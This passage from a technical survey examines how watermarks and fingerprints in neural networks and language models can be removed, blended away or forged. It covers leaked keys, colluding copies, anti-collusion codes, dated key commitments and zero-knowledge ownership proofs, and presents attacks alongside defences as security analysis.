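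The theorem assumes that, after seeing the marked biases, the adversary believes the original ones are normally distributed around them, with standard deviation ε for each token and every direction equally likely. A change of length r to the biases then shifts the owner's total by a random amount, typically about εr.

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the owner requires half of the expected total. The adversary needs to reduce the total by nε²/2, which takes a change of length about nε/2. The mark has length ε√n, so the change must be about 112 times as long. Even a change that large would reduce the total enough only about one time in six, because the adversary has to guess the direction.

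Christ and colleagues prove the general version. To have more than a negligible chance of removing the mark, the adversary must make a change whose length is at least of the order of

εn / √(log n).

When lost quality is measured by the distance from the original biases, the adversary must either keep the mark or badly damage the model.

The assumption about what the adversary knows is hard to satisfy. Zhao and colleagues note that the scheme requires a change to the architecture, and an adversary who notices the added biases can guess that the original values were all zero. Even if the model had biases before marking, the mark favours the same tokens in every context. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) point out in *OpenStamp* that adversaries can reverse-engineer such fixed preferences. An adversary who has done so no longer considers all directions equally likely.

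The theorem also cannot cover an adversary who knows enough about good text to train a comparable model, as Christ and colleagues acknowledge. And it gives no protection once the key or the clean checkpoint leaks. The adversary can then recover the original model with no loss of quality, either by using the key to subtract Δ from the marked biases or by copying the original biases back from the clean checkpoint.

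Another theorem covers checks that use only the model's text. The owner adds up the entries of Δ for all the distinct tokens in a text, and marked text tends to have a higher total. The guarantee requires many distinct tokens, and enough of them must come from points where the model had several similarly likely choices. It also applies only to adversaries who change nothing but the output biases. Christ and colleagues argue that an adversary who could succeed by changing other weights could use the result to find suitable bias changes, but they leave the proof to future work.

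The guarantee is weak for texts of ordinary length. The proof bounds the chance of missing a marked text at roughly exp(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of distinct tokens. With ε = 0.3 and 100 distinct tokens, the bound is 44 per cent, and reducing it to 1 per cent would take nearly 570 distinct tokens. Most of the 300-token responses in the experiments had fewer than 100 distinct tokens.

Christ and colleagues tried to remove the watermark from the open model OPT-6.7B by adding more random noise to its biases. With noise as strong as the mark, the owner still detected more than 80 per cent of responses once ε reached 0.6. With noise twice as strong and ε = 1, at least half remained detectable, but another language model rated the text's quality at zero out of 100, compared with about 60 for the unmarked model. These results fit the theorem, in which the adversary has to guess, but the experiment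 did not test an adversary who learns a better direction by fine-tuning.

### How much evidence a modification can erase

Bakshi and colleagues designed OpenStamp to avoid a fixed preference for the same tokens. It changes the output layer, a matrix that turns the model's internal state h into a score, or logit, for each token. The owner adds the matrix

ΔW = GSP.

P transforms the internal state so that passages with similar meanings end up close together. S uses the result to choose "green lists" of favoured tokens, usually blending several. G contains the lists, which the owner generates from a secret seed. Each token's logit therefore rises by an amount that depends on the context. The mark is "low-rank" because every change it makes combines a limited number of lists.

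To check a text, the owner compares how probable each token is under the marked model and the stored clean model:

evidence = log(marked probability / clean probability)

Suppose one list applies fully, its tokens have a total probability of 25 per cent in the clean model, and the mark adds 1 to their logits. Their total probability rises to 47.5 per cent. Each green token then adds 0.64 to the evidence and every other token subtracts 0.36, so marked text gains about 0.12 per token on average.

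*Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2027) calculates how far a later modification can reduce this average. It describes a modification by its span R, the largest change it makes to any logit minus the smallest. Raising some logits by 0.2 and lowering others by 0.1, for example, gives a span of 0.3. Adding the same amount to every logit gives a span of zero and has no effect on the text.

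To find the worst case, they rank the tokens from least to most evidence. For the j lowest, Q is their total probability in the marked model and C is their contribution to the average evidence. If the average before the modification is k, the lowest possible average afterwards is

min over j of [k + (eᴿ − 1)C] / [1 + (eᴿ − 1)Q].

In the example, k is 0.118. The lowest-ranked tokens are the non-green ones, with Q = 0.525 and C = −0.187. A span of 0.24 can halve the average evidence, and a span of 0.49 can reduce it to zero. This bound is exact, because some modification with the given span achieves it at that point in the text.

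Shekhar and colleagues tested ordinary modifications of two marked models on 64-token texts. They set the threshold at log 100, or about 4.6, which guarantees that at most 1 per cent of the clean model's own texts pass. The guarantee does not cover human writing.

| Model and modification | Average span | Average span that could halve the evidence | Texts detected | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
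| Llama-2-7B, unmodified | 0 | 0.44 | 94.8% | None |
| 8-bit quantisation | 1.78 | 0.44 | 94.8% | +0.6% |
| 30% pruning | 7.91 | 0.43 | 90.8% | +18.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 10.42 | 0.44 | 28.8% | −8.9% |
| Mistral-7B, unmodified | 0 | 0.36 | 85.4% | None |
| 8-bit quantisation | 1.07 | 0.37 | 86.0% | +0.1% |
| 30% pruning | 4.42 | 0.37 | 85.6% | +6.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 9.03 | 0.36 | 11.6% | −5.1% |

Even quantisation, whose span was roughly three to four times as large as the one that could halve the evidence, did almost no harm, because most of its changes had little to do with the mark. A second formula accounts for this by estimating the loss of evidence from how closely the logit changes line up with the mark. For fine-tuning, it predicted an average loss of 0.216 per token on Llama and 0.182 on Mistral, and the measured losses were 0.211 and 0.167. Over 64 tokens, the measured losses come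 to about 13.5 and 10.7, well above the threshold of 4.6.

The light fine-tuning took 500 steps on about 2 million tokens of ordinary web text and changed only the layers before the marked output layer. It probably weakened the mark because ordinary text does not favour the secret lists, so training on it pushes the model's word choices back towards normal. The adversary needed no secret information, and the model became slightly better at predicting the test text.

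Some evidence of the watermark remained after fine-tuning. A text from the fine-tuned model still scored higher than one from the clean model 97.5 per cent of the time for Llama and 93.0 per cent for Mistral. Longer texts would therefore recover some of the missed detections. A lower threshold would too, but at the risk of more false alarms.

Shekhar and colleagues also tried to turn the bounds for single tokens into a guarantee for whole texts. They calculated a 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of texts the owner would miss. The limit was 100 per cent in all eight cases, including the two unmodified models, so it was valid but gave the owner no information. An owner who has only a suspect's text also cannot measure the span, because that requires the modified model's logits.

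The bound for a single token holds whatever the adversary knows, but secrecy affects how close they can get to it. The worst modification raises exactly the tokens that carry the least evidence, and an adversary without the key or the clean model cannot identify those tokens. Someone with the seed could regenerate the green lists and look for their pattern in the output layer, but would still have to estimate S and P.

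The clean output layer is even more useful, because subtracting it from the marked one gives ΔW exactly. Bakshi and colleagues therefore tell developers to keep it private, and they do not recommend the scheme for models whose original weights are already public. An adversary who has the original layer can put it back without any training, whereas rebuilding it takes a lot of training. When Bakshi and colleagues replaced the layer with random numbers and retrained it on 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the marked version.

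## Leaked keys, unmarked copies and differently marked copies

Most of the defences described so far assume that the adversary has neither the key nor the unmarked checkpoint. Some people at the company that owns the model have both. Whoever runs the embedding program handles the model before and after marking, and other staff may store the key or archive old checkpoints. If the owner marks each copy differently, customers can also learn something about the watermark by comparing their copies, though less than these insiders can.

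### The clean checkpoint

An adversary who has the unmarked checkpoint doesn't need to remove the watermark. They can use that model, and the owner's check will correctly find no mark.

The marked model is still useful for comparison, because in an additive scheme it exposes the key. Block and colleagues mark a model by adding noise ε to its weights θ. With three weights, the subtraction looks like this:

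| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked model, θ + ε | 0.53 | −0.33 | 0.85 |
| Clean checkpoint, θ | 0.52 | −0.31 | 0.84 |
| Difference, ε | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

Conversely, anyone with the marked model and a leaked file of ε can recover θ. Someone who has the marked model therefore needs only the key or the clean checkpoint to get the other.

If the owner trained the mark in over many steps, the difference between the marked model and the clean checkpoint mixes the mark with everything else the training changed. The clean checkpoint then reveals less about the key, but it is just as good a replacement for the marked model.

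An adversary may have only a less capable, unmarked model related to the marked one, such as the public model the owner started from. They can blend the two models by averaging their weights. If the clean model has weights θ and the marked model has weights θ + ε, the average is θ + ε/2, so an even blend with the clean model halves an additive mark. Many people blend models for innocent reasons, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 blended models, according to *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026).

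Scharff and colleagues train a language model to favour secret words. At each training step, they blend the model with its clean base in a random proportion and adjust the weights so that the blend favours those words too. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the share of marked texts they could detect after one common type of blending by 25 percentage points on average, and by up to 51. Before blending, the two versions were about equally detectable in English, at 98.0 and 98.7 per cent. This kind of training doesn't help against someone who uses the clean model unblended.

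### The key

Someone with the key still has to change the model, but knows which change to make. In the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, each bit depends on a weighted sum of 576 numbers, and the key is the matrix X, which holds the multipliers. A random change to those numbers mostly cancels out in the sum. A change along the matching row of X moves the sum about √576 = 24 times as far as a random change of the same length.

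Suppose the message has 64 bits and the owner requires 56 to match, so nine wrong bits make the check fail. The nine directions are nearly at right angles to one another, so the combined change is only about three times as long as the change for one bit. It is still about an eighth of the length of a random change that would typically move the sums as far. The adversary can also run the owner's check after every adjustment and stop as soon as it fails.

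A leaked trigger set is even easier to exploit. Sakhnovych (2024), in *Black-box Model Watermarking in Federated Learning*, leaves this case out of the experiments because the adversary would only have to retrain the network on the triggers with different labels. A host doesn't need to retrain, because it can ignore a known trigger or pass it to another model, as Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023) point out in *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*.

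An adversary may need only part of the trigger set to block proof of ownership. With 100 triggers and ten classes, Sakhnovych requires 47 correct answers as proof. An adversary who has 54 of the triggers and changes the model's answers to all of them leaves at most 46 correct answers.

If the seed for WoE, a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, leaks, an adversary no longer has to search for the experts that carry the mark. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the models that te Lintelo and colleagues marked, 1,020 experts could carry the mark, and an adversary with the seed can identify the three that do. The adversary can then disable or retrain those three and leave the rest of the model alone.

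### Giving each recipient a different mark

Boenisch describes how an owner can trace leaks by putting a unique identifier, such as a serial number, in each copy. But training a separate copy of a large language model for every customer would be very expensive. Liu and colleagues avoid this by training a set of small weight adjustments once and combining them differently for each licensee. A licensee's codeword has 16 positions, each with one of four symbols, so the owner trains 64 adjustments, one for each symbol at each position. To issue a copy, the owner adds the 16 adjustments that match the licensee's codeword to the base model.

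Each position has its own secret trigger, a rare string that the owner puts at the start of a prompt. The trigger activates that position's adjustment, which steers the model towards a particular set of experts. That set identifies the symbol. An owner who has the weights can also measure directly which adjustments they contain.

Both methods identified the right licensee every time in tests with up to 10,000 licensees. With only the text of the replies, Liu and colleagues needed 128 queries per copy and recovered 234 of 240 codewords in full. After an attacker removed the least-used half of the experts in the marked layers, the choice of experts correctly identified between 12 and 73 per cent of copies, depending on the model, while measuring the adjustments to the weights still identified all of them.

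This kind of marking makes it possible for the owner's staff to frame a licensee. Anyone with the base model and the 64 adjustments can build a copy with any licensee's codeword and leak it. An owner who accuses a licensee therefore needs records of who could have made or handled the copy, as well as the mark.

### What recipients learn by comparing copies

Suppose the owner of the three-weight model gives a second customer a copy with different noise.

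| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy, θ + ε₁ | 0.53 | −0.33 | 0.85 |
| Second copy, θ + ε₂ | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.87 |
| Difference, ε₁ − ε₂ | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Average, θ + (ε₁ + ε₂)/2 | 0.515 | −0.315 | 0.860 |

Subtracting one copy from the other cancels the clean weights, so the customers learn the difference between their marks but neither mark on its own. They also learn where the marks are, because GaussMark changes only part of one layer and the copies match everywhere else. Both sets of noise have the same spread, so the customers' best estimate of ε₁ is half the difference. Subtracting that estimate from the first copy gives the average of the two copies, so averaging already makes full use of the comparison.

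If n customers average their copies, the result is

θ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ)/n,

and each mark has 1/n of its original strength. The GaussMark score of a text should fall by about the same factor. If texts from a single copy typically score 8, texts from an average of four copies would score about 2, below the threshold of 3.09. The score grows roughly with the square root of a text's length, so the owner would need about 16 times as much text to get back to 8. The average also approaches the clean model. With 100 copies, the remaining noise is a tenth of its original size.

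Experiments on image generators support the same conclusion. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, with existing fingerprinting methods, colluders can combine their models into one whose mark does not reliably match any of theirs. They need no retraining, and image quality does not drop. Guo and colleagues describe a second form of collusion, in which customers build a model from parts of one another's models.

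### Anti-collusion codes

An owner can choose the marks so that a mixture of copies still identifies the colluders who made it. *DeepMarks* (2018) takes its codes from block designs, which are collections of sets with controlled overlaps. In the larger of its two codes, each recipient has a set of 6 positions out of 31, and any two recipients share exactly one position. Five colluders can cover at most five of an innocent recipient's six positions, so an owner who can tell from the averaged model which positions belong to at least one colluder can clear that recipient. Six colluders could cover all six positions and make the innocent recipient look guilty.

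The test results matched this calculation. The larger code resisted up to five colluders, even after fine-tuning, and a smaller one with sets of 4 positions out of 13 resisted three. But these designs contain only as many sets as positions, so the larger code can serve only 31 recipients and the smaller one 13.

Tardos codes can serve thousands. For each position, the owner secretly chooses how likely each symbol is, then draws every recipient's symbol at random with those probabilities. When a leaked model shows a symbol that had probability p, each recipient's score changes by

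+√((1 − p)/p) if they had that symbol, and

−√(p/(1 − p)) if they did not.

For a symbol with a probability of 10 per cent, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. An innocent recipient matches one time in ten, so the gains and losses cancel on average. The owner accuses anyone whose total passes a threshold.

The code has to be longer if more people collude. Each symbol in the leaked model comes from one of c colluders, so the evidence against any one of them grows roughly as m/c over m positions. Innocent recipients' scores drift up and down by about √m. The guilty stand out only if m/c is several times √m, which means that m must grow with c². *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026), a study of image marks, gives the length as proportional to

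c² log(N/δ),

where N is the number of recipients and δ is the accepted probability of error. Doubling the number of colluders therefore makes the code four times as long. With δ at one in a million, going from 100 recipients to 10,000 adds only 25 per cent.

Liu and colleagues use Tardos-style codes, and 16 positions is short for such a code. They say their scheme resists averaging by coalitions up to a size that depends on the code and the number of licensees. An owner who can read the weights may do better than the formula suggests, because an average of two copies should contain both customers' adjustments at half strength.

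### Tests on image classifiers

Tardos codes rely on the marking assumption that colluders can produce only symbols that at least one of them received. This assumption does not always hold for neural networks. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González trained 100 copies of a small network that reads handwritten digits. The copies had the same triggers, but each had its own list of labels for them. Averaging two copies gave 4.3 per cent of the triggers a label that neither copy had for them, and pruning the averaged network raised this to 31.7 per cent.

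The owner could compensate by making more queries. In tests that included 2,500 coalitions of six, some of which then fine-tuned or pruned the model, the check always found a colluder. With shared triggers, finding one leaker among 100 users took 18 queries on average, compared with 600 if each user had separate triggers.

With access to the weights, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González could look for every colluder at once. They gave each user a direction at right angles to all the others and measured how closely the leaked weights aligned with each one. In an equal mixture of c copies, the expected alignment is 1/√c for each colluder and zero for everyone else. This is consistent with the 1/n above, because each mark shrinks to 1/c and the combined mark to 1/√c, and the measurement divides the first by the second.

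An owner who expects colluders only to average their copies can use a more specialised code. *On Anti-collusion Codes for Averaging Attack in Multimedia Fingerprinting* (2025) defines codes that identify the exact group of colluders, up to a fixed size, from the average of their codewords. These codes can serve more recipients than earlier codes of the same length, but the definition does not cover customers who paste parts of their models together.

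### Coalitions that run several language models

Averaging weights may be a poor way to remove fingerprints from language models. *OML* (2024) cites evidence that it fails even when every copy has different fingerprints, and treats it as a weak attack. In a stronger attack, a coalition keeps the copies separate, sends each question to all of them and compares the answers. If only one copy has been trained to reply "lantern" to a question, the disagreement exposes the fingerprint, and the host can give another copy's answer instead.

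Owners can counter this by putting the same fingerprint in several copies. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), each fingerprint goes into each copy with a probability of 24.3 per cent. The chance that three colluders' copies all contain a given fingerprint is therefore about 1.4 per cent, so they share about 29 fingerprints from a set of 2,048. Their copies agree on those 29, so the colluders have no reason to withhold the answers. An innocent customer's copy contains only about seven of the 29, so the owner can identify the coalition from the pattern. With 2,048 copies in circulation, detection of three colluders was nearly perfect once the set contained more than 2,048 fingerprints.

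The number required rises steeply with coalition size but only logarithmically with the number of copies. According to the paper, large coalitions should be rare because a host that runs K copies pays K times as much for every answer.

*OML* also covers colluding hosts that answer by majority vote. A scheme that can identify three colluders who answer only when they all agree can also identify five who use a majority vote, because three matching answers are enough to win.

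*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) arranges the overlaps so that every pair of copies shares at least two fingerprints. N copies need N(N − 1) fingerprints, which is 90 for ten copies and 9,900 for a hundred, so the random method suits a vendor with many customers much better.

### Insiders in federated training

Participants in federated training repeatedly receive new copies of the model. A dishonest participant doesn't need an accomplice, because it could join under two identities and combine the two copies, as Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) note in *BlackCATT*.

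They found that the Tardos method for digit readers does not carry over easily to larger networks. Averaging two copies of an ordinary image classifier preserved its accuracy but drastically reduced the number of triggers that worked. To counter this, the server simulates the attack while marking each copy. It averages the copy with several others, one at a time, and trains the copy so that each average gives a label belonging to one of the two participants. The server also adjusts the trigger pictures to make this easier.

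The experiment involved 20 participants and 250 triggers over 1,500 rounds of training. The table shows how often the server failed to identify any colluder when it used the final triggers.

| Network and pictures | Copies leaked from | Accuracy before averaging | Missed, two colluders | Missed, five colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Round 1,500 | 87.6% | 0% | 54% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Round 250 | 86.5% | 100% | 100% |
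| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Round 1,500 | 70.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Round 250 | 68.9% | 72% | 100% |

Early copies are a serious weakness. Participants who kept their models from round 250 usually escaped detection and lost little more than one percentage point of accuracy. The server does better if it also keeps its old triggers. With the triggers from round 250, it missed two colluders 63 per cent of the time for VGG16 and 8 per cent for ResNet-18.

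False accusations are also possible. The 2023 study found that making the labels more equally likely reduced the number of queries needed. When Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tried this on the larger networks, they sometimes accused innocent participants, so they returned to a more cautious setting. The formula for false alarms assumes that the triggers are independent of their labels, and adjusting the triggers during training can break that assumption.

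**Subtracting an early mark.** Sakhnovych studied participants who use early copies to attack a mark that every participant shares. In one common design, the server teaches the network its triggers before the first round. If the server starts from a public network, a participant can download the same starting weights, and the first model they receive differs from it by little more than the mark. They save that difference and later subtract a multiple of it from the finished network:

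new weights = final weights − α(weights just after marking − weights just before)

On CIFAR-10, with the images spread evenly among 20 participants, the attack with α = 1.25 left an average of no more than 40 of the 100 triggers working, whatever their type, and reduced the networks' accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points. The watermark's original direction evidently still mattered after 50 rounds of further training. The attack also succeeded in every run when each participant had only two of the ten classes, though it reduced accuracy more.

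Results on handwritten digits were less consistent. With evenly spread data, every run had a value of α that worked, but that value varied between runs, and an attacker without the triggers could not have tested which one worked. With unevenly spread data, only one run succeeded.

Participants can also use early copies to reconstruct pictures that act like the triggers, then train the final network to answer them differently. An early copy has learned the triggers but little of its real task, so it may give cleaner reconstructions. For abstract trigger images on CIFAR-10, reconstruction from the final network alone failed in all three runs, but reconstruction from some pairs of copies that included an earlier one succeeded in two of the three.

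### Protecting the key and the clean checkpoint

Researchers have tested several changes to the marks themselves, but most of the organisational remedies are only proposals.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Train the mark to survive blending | Scharff and colleagues tested it on language models |
| Use anti-collusion codes | Tested on image classifiers and language models |
| Strengthen the mark gradually during federated training | Sakhnovych tested it, with mixed results |
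| Give each participant a separate secret | Yang and colleagues tested it in federated training |
| Split one key into shares | Proposed; standard in cryptography |
| Separate embedding from other access to the model | Proposed |
| Isolate the clean checkpoint | Several schemes assume it, without a test |
| Destroy the clean checkpoint | Proposed; impossible for some schemes |

Sakhnovych proposes keeping the mark weak while the network is still poor and strengthening it as accuracy improves. No participant then receives a fully marked but otherwise untrained network, the best starting point for the subtraction attack. With this change, one way of combining early copies succeeded on at most 25 of 48 networks, down from at most 30 of 47. But another way worked about as well as before, and ordinary reconstruction from the final network succeeded slightly more often, in 44 of 95 cases instead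 of 37.

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *FedZKP*, divide the proof of ownership among the participants. Each one keeps a secret string s and publishes a matrix A and the result of

y = As ⊕ e,

where e is a string of random errors. Cryptographers believe that finding s from A and y is extremely hard. The server combines everyone's public values into a short digest, which becomes the watermark, and a participant can later prove knowledge of s without revealing it. A curious employee at the server therefore never has a secret to leak. This protects the claim of ownership better than it protects the mark. The digest is public and the participants embed it themselves, so one of them could still try to erase it.

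An owner with a single key can split it between two employees. If the key is 1011, one employee could hold the random string 0110 and the other could hold 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random string differ. Neither employee can learn anything about the key from one string alone, but together they can restore it. The complete key still has to exist on some machine whenever the owner marks or checks a model, so splitting protects it mainly in storage.

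A single machine could generate the key, mark the weights and release only the marked copy, which would keep the key from the engineers who ship and run the model. The machine's administrators could still take the key and the unmarked weights, but there might be only two or three of them instead of a whole department.

Destroying the clean checkpoint is the most complete remedy where the scheme allows it. Owners who use a trigger set or the scheme of Uchida and colleagues can delete every unmarked version, because they don't need one to check for the watermark. Owners who use GaussMark or WoE must keep the clean checkpoint and can only isolate it. The same applies to the scheme of Liu and colleagues, which needs the base model to issue each new copy.

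## What ownership checks reveal, and how to limit it

Even if an owner keeps a key safe from careless or dishonest staff, an ordinary ownership check reveals part of the secret to someone else, such as the host who answers the owner's queries or the court that wants to see how the check works. *PVMark* (2025), a scheme for checking marks in generated text, addresses the resulting dilemma. If the owner shows the key in court, adversaries can use it to remove the mark, but if the owner withholds it, nobody else can confirm the result.

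### One trigger set, two disputes

Suppose an owner has trained a ten-class network to give preset labels to 100 secret pictures, as Adi and colleagues did, and two companies are running stolen copies.

In the first dispute, the owner sends all 100 pictures to the first company's service, which gives the expected label for 95 of them. The company's server logs every picture and answer. Because the stolen network still carries the mark, those 95 answers are the secret labels, so the log now holds almost the entire key. The owner then goes to court and gives the pictures to an expert, who passes them to the other side's expert for comment.

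By the second dispute, the second company may have obtained the trigger set from the first company or the court papers. It can then compare each incoming picture with the trigger set and return a different label for any match. The owner's score falls to zero, even though the service still runs the same network.

*iSeal* (2025) addresses part of this problem by keeping some of the secret behind a language model's fingerprint in a separate encoder, so that nobody can work out the fingerprint from the weights alone. However, the owner's queries still pass through the thief's machine.

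An owner who reads a watermark directly from the weights sends no queries, so the key never appears in a host's log. But an expert needs the secret matrix to repeat the calculation in Uchida and colleagues' scheme, and anyone who obtains the matrix from the expert knows which changes to the weights would flip each bit.

### Choosing a key after seeing the model

A court also has to consider that the claimant may be lying. Someone with white-box access can look for a key that an unmarked model already satisfies. With Uchida and colleagues' scheme, they could apply any random matrix to the layer and claim the resulting bits as their message, which would give a perfect match.

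*MeMark* tested this kind of forging on a small spiking network, in which each neuron builds up a charge and sends a pulse when the charge reaches a threshold. The key contains a secret input, a message and a list of positions, each of which is one neuron at one time step. Each bit is 1 if the charge at its position has reached the threshold and 0 otherwise. The network's output can carry an optional second message, in which each bit depends on which of two chosen tokens scores higher.

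The researchers kept the network's weights fixed and let a false claimant fit more and more of the key. The strictest check required at least 22 of 32 bits to match in both messages.

| What the claimant fits to the model | Internal bits matched | Output bits matched | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random key) | 13 | 20 | No |
| Secret input only | 18 | 20 | No |
| Positions and bit values | 32 | 16 | No |
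| Positions, bit values and secret input | 32 | 17 | No |
| All of these and the pairs of output tokens | 32 | 32 | Yes |

Fitting only the input is hard because one input has to produce the right charge at 32 fixed positions, but a claimant who can also fit the positions and bit values needs no skill, since they can pick any 32 positions and record the bit values there. The second message stopped this claimant, but not one who could also choose the output tokens. The fitted keys scored higher than the genuine ones on *MeMark*'s continuous score, which measures how far each charge is from the threshold.

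### Committing to a key before release

The remedy in *MeMark* is to fix the key before anyone outside can inspect the model. The owner calculates

c = H(K, owner, release, H(M)),

where H is a cryptographic hash, K is the key and M is the marked model. The owner sends c to an independent time-stamping service and only then publishes the model. Nobody can work out K from c, because K contains at least 128 bits of randomness. In a dispute, the owner reveals K and the other details. The verifier recalculates c, confirms that its date is earlier than the suspect model's release, and runs the check with that key. A key that someone fitted after the release would have too late a date.

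Dated commitments also help when a thief adds a real mark to a stolen model. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) tests this attack by using 5,000 of the original training pictures to train a second trigger set into networks marked with Adi and colleagues' scheme. On CIFAR-10, the thief's mark worked on 98 per cent of its triggers and the owner's on 98.2 per cent, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On handwritten digits, the owner's mark fell to 48.8 per cent and the thief's reached 93 per cent. The network therefore doesn't show which mark came first, but the dates of the commitments can.

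Li and colleagues point out that if the earliest registration decides ownership, as in the scheme DAWN, a thief can win by registering first. An insider who sees the finished model a week before its release could fit a key to it and register that key before the owner does. An owner can reduce this risk by registering as soon as the marked weights exist.

Shared ancestry between models also makes false claims possible. A claimant could fit a key to a popular open model, register the key, and wait for other companies to release fine-tuned versions, many of which would still match. The registration would predate all of those versions. A verifier should therefore test the key on the open model too, and reject the claim if the key matches there.

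A claimant can also register a great many keys and hope that one of them matches somebody's model later. *MeMark* mentions this risk without measuring it, but its main rule, which requires 51 of 64 bits to match, allows an estimate. An honest key has random message bits, so its chance of passing on an unrelated model is about 9.4 × 10⁻⁷, or roughly one in a million. If someone registers a million independent keys, the chance that at least one passes on a given model is

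1 − (1 − 9.4 × 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 61 per cent.

Registering many keys can be easy, because a single hash can cover a list of a million. The verifier could allow for this by requiring more matching bits. A threshold of 59 would bring the overall risk back below one in a million, but the 20 genuine keys in the experiment matched between 55 and 62 bits, so some true owners would fail. It seems better to accept one key per release and require claimants to disclose everything they have registered, although a cheat could still register under several names.

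Finally, the owner opens the commitment by revealing the key K. A commitment protects against false claims, but the key is no longer secret after the first dispute.

### Revealing a few triggers at a time

Owners can make a trigger set last longer by committing to each picture and label separately. Li and colleagues describe Adi and colleagues' scheme as working this way, with the owner opening only some of the commitments in any one dispute. The procedure has four steps:

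1. Before release, the owner publishes a separate commitment for each of the 100 triggers.
2. In a dispute, the verifier picks 20 of them at random.
3. The owner opens those 20, and the verifier confirms that they match the published commitments.
4. The verifier sends the 20 pictures to the suspect model and counts the prearranged answers.

The verifier has to choose which of the 100 triggers to open. An unrelated network with ten classes would give the prearranged label for about ten of them by chance. If the claimant could choose and had already queried the network, they could open only those ten and show a perfect score.

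If the verifier uses 20 of the 100 triggers in each dispute and requires ten matches, the owner has enough triggers for five disputes, and an unrelated network is wrongly identified as a copy about once in 140,000 tries. However, this check is less reliable for damaged copies. A stolen copy that still responds to 80 per cent of the triggers will almost always be caught, but one that responds to 40 per cent will be caught only about a quarter of the time. Checking all 100 triggers with a threshold of 27 would catch the second copy more than 99 per cent of the time.

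*MeMark* tested what an attacker gains from a partly revealed key. The researchers gave the attacker the secret input and a quarter, half or three-quarters of the positions and bits, then let them use this information to retrain the network. The attacker flipped every revealed bit, but none of the hidden ones changed. If the owner has revealed 16 of 32 bits, a later check should therefore ignore those and use the other 16. An unrelated model would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching all 16.

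Revealing part of a trigger set may weaken the rest. The pictures in a set often share a style, and Lee and colleagues showed that an adversary who knows how a scheme makes its triggers can sometimes train a network to ignore similar ones. If an owner reveals 20 of 100 triggers, those examples would show an adversary the style better than a published description would, so the other 80 could become less useful.

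### A trusted verifier

An owner can instead give the whole key to one trusted party, who runs the check and announces only the result. *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme of this type called TOPMark. The trusted party receives the trigger set and a secret cryptographic key, queries the suspect model and takes its few highest class probabilities. It sets aside the top class, uses the secret key to sort the remaining classes into two groups, and reads a bit from the group averages.

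The sorting rule has no adjustable parameters. Hu and colleagues avoided a trained decoder because a dishonest claimant could train one until it found a mark in someone else's model. A fixed rule gives a claimant less to adjust, but one who could choose the triggers or the secret key after seeing the model could still search for a combination that works, so the authority should also require claimants to commit to both beforehand.

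A trusted verifier keeps the key out of court papers, but the triggers still appear in the host's log because the verifier has to send the same ones the owner would have sent. The verifier also becomes an attractive target. If it serves 50 developers, one dishonest employee could leak 50 keys. The owner can limit the damage by giving the verifier only the triggers for the current dispute.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

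A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner show that the check passes without giving anyone the key. The owner, called the prover, turns the check into a long list of equations in which some numbers are public and others are private. The prover then produces a short proof that it knows private numbers satisfying every equation. A prover whose claim is false has a negligible chance of producing a valid proof, and the verifier learns nothing about the private numbers except that they satisfy the equations. The idea is older than neural-network watermarks. *VOW* (2026), which concerns text watermarks, cites a 2001 paper by Adelsbach and Sadeghi on zero-knowledge watermark detection and proof of ownership.

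Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023), in *ZKROWNN*, built what they call the first complete system of this kind for neural networks. It proves the presence of a DeepSigns mark in the network's activations. The suspect model and the permitted share of wrong bits are public. The trigger inputs, the message, the secret matrix that turns activations into bits, and the choice of layer are private. The equations cover these steps:

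1. Run the suspect model on the secret triggers as far as the marked layer.
2. Average the activations there.
3. Multiply the averages by the secret matrix.
4. Squash each result into the range from 0 to 1, and read a 1 if it is at least 0.5.
5. Compare the bits with the secret message, and output "yes" if few enough are wrong.

Before the owner can prove ownership, a trusted party has to run a setup specific to these equations, which produces one file for the prover and another for the verifiers. The party must then destroy the random numbers it used, because anyone who had them could forge proofs. Sheybani and colleagues tested two small networks, each with a 32-bit mark in the first hidden layer, on a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory.

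| | Handwritten digits, fully connected network | CIFAR-10, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | 2.1 million | 0.6 million |
| Setup | 68 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Time to prove | 45 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Size of proof | 127 bytes | 127 bytes |
| Verifier's file | 16 MB | 35 KB |
| Time to verify | 29 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |

The proof is the same size however long the calculation is, and any number of people can verify it without contacting the owner again. In the example of the two companies, the owner could use the same key in both disputes. The proof uses a copy of the suspect's weights, so no triggers pass through the host's server. However, the owner has to obtain those weights first, probably through a court order.

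The design's equations stop at the marked layer, and the verifier must know them, so they seem to reveal which layer is marked, even though the algorithm lists that as private. Proving a mark in a deeper layer also takes longer.

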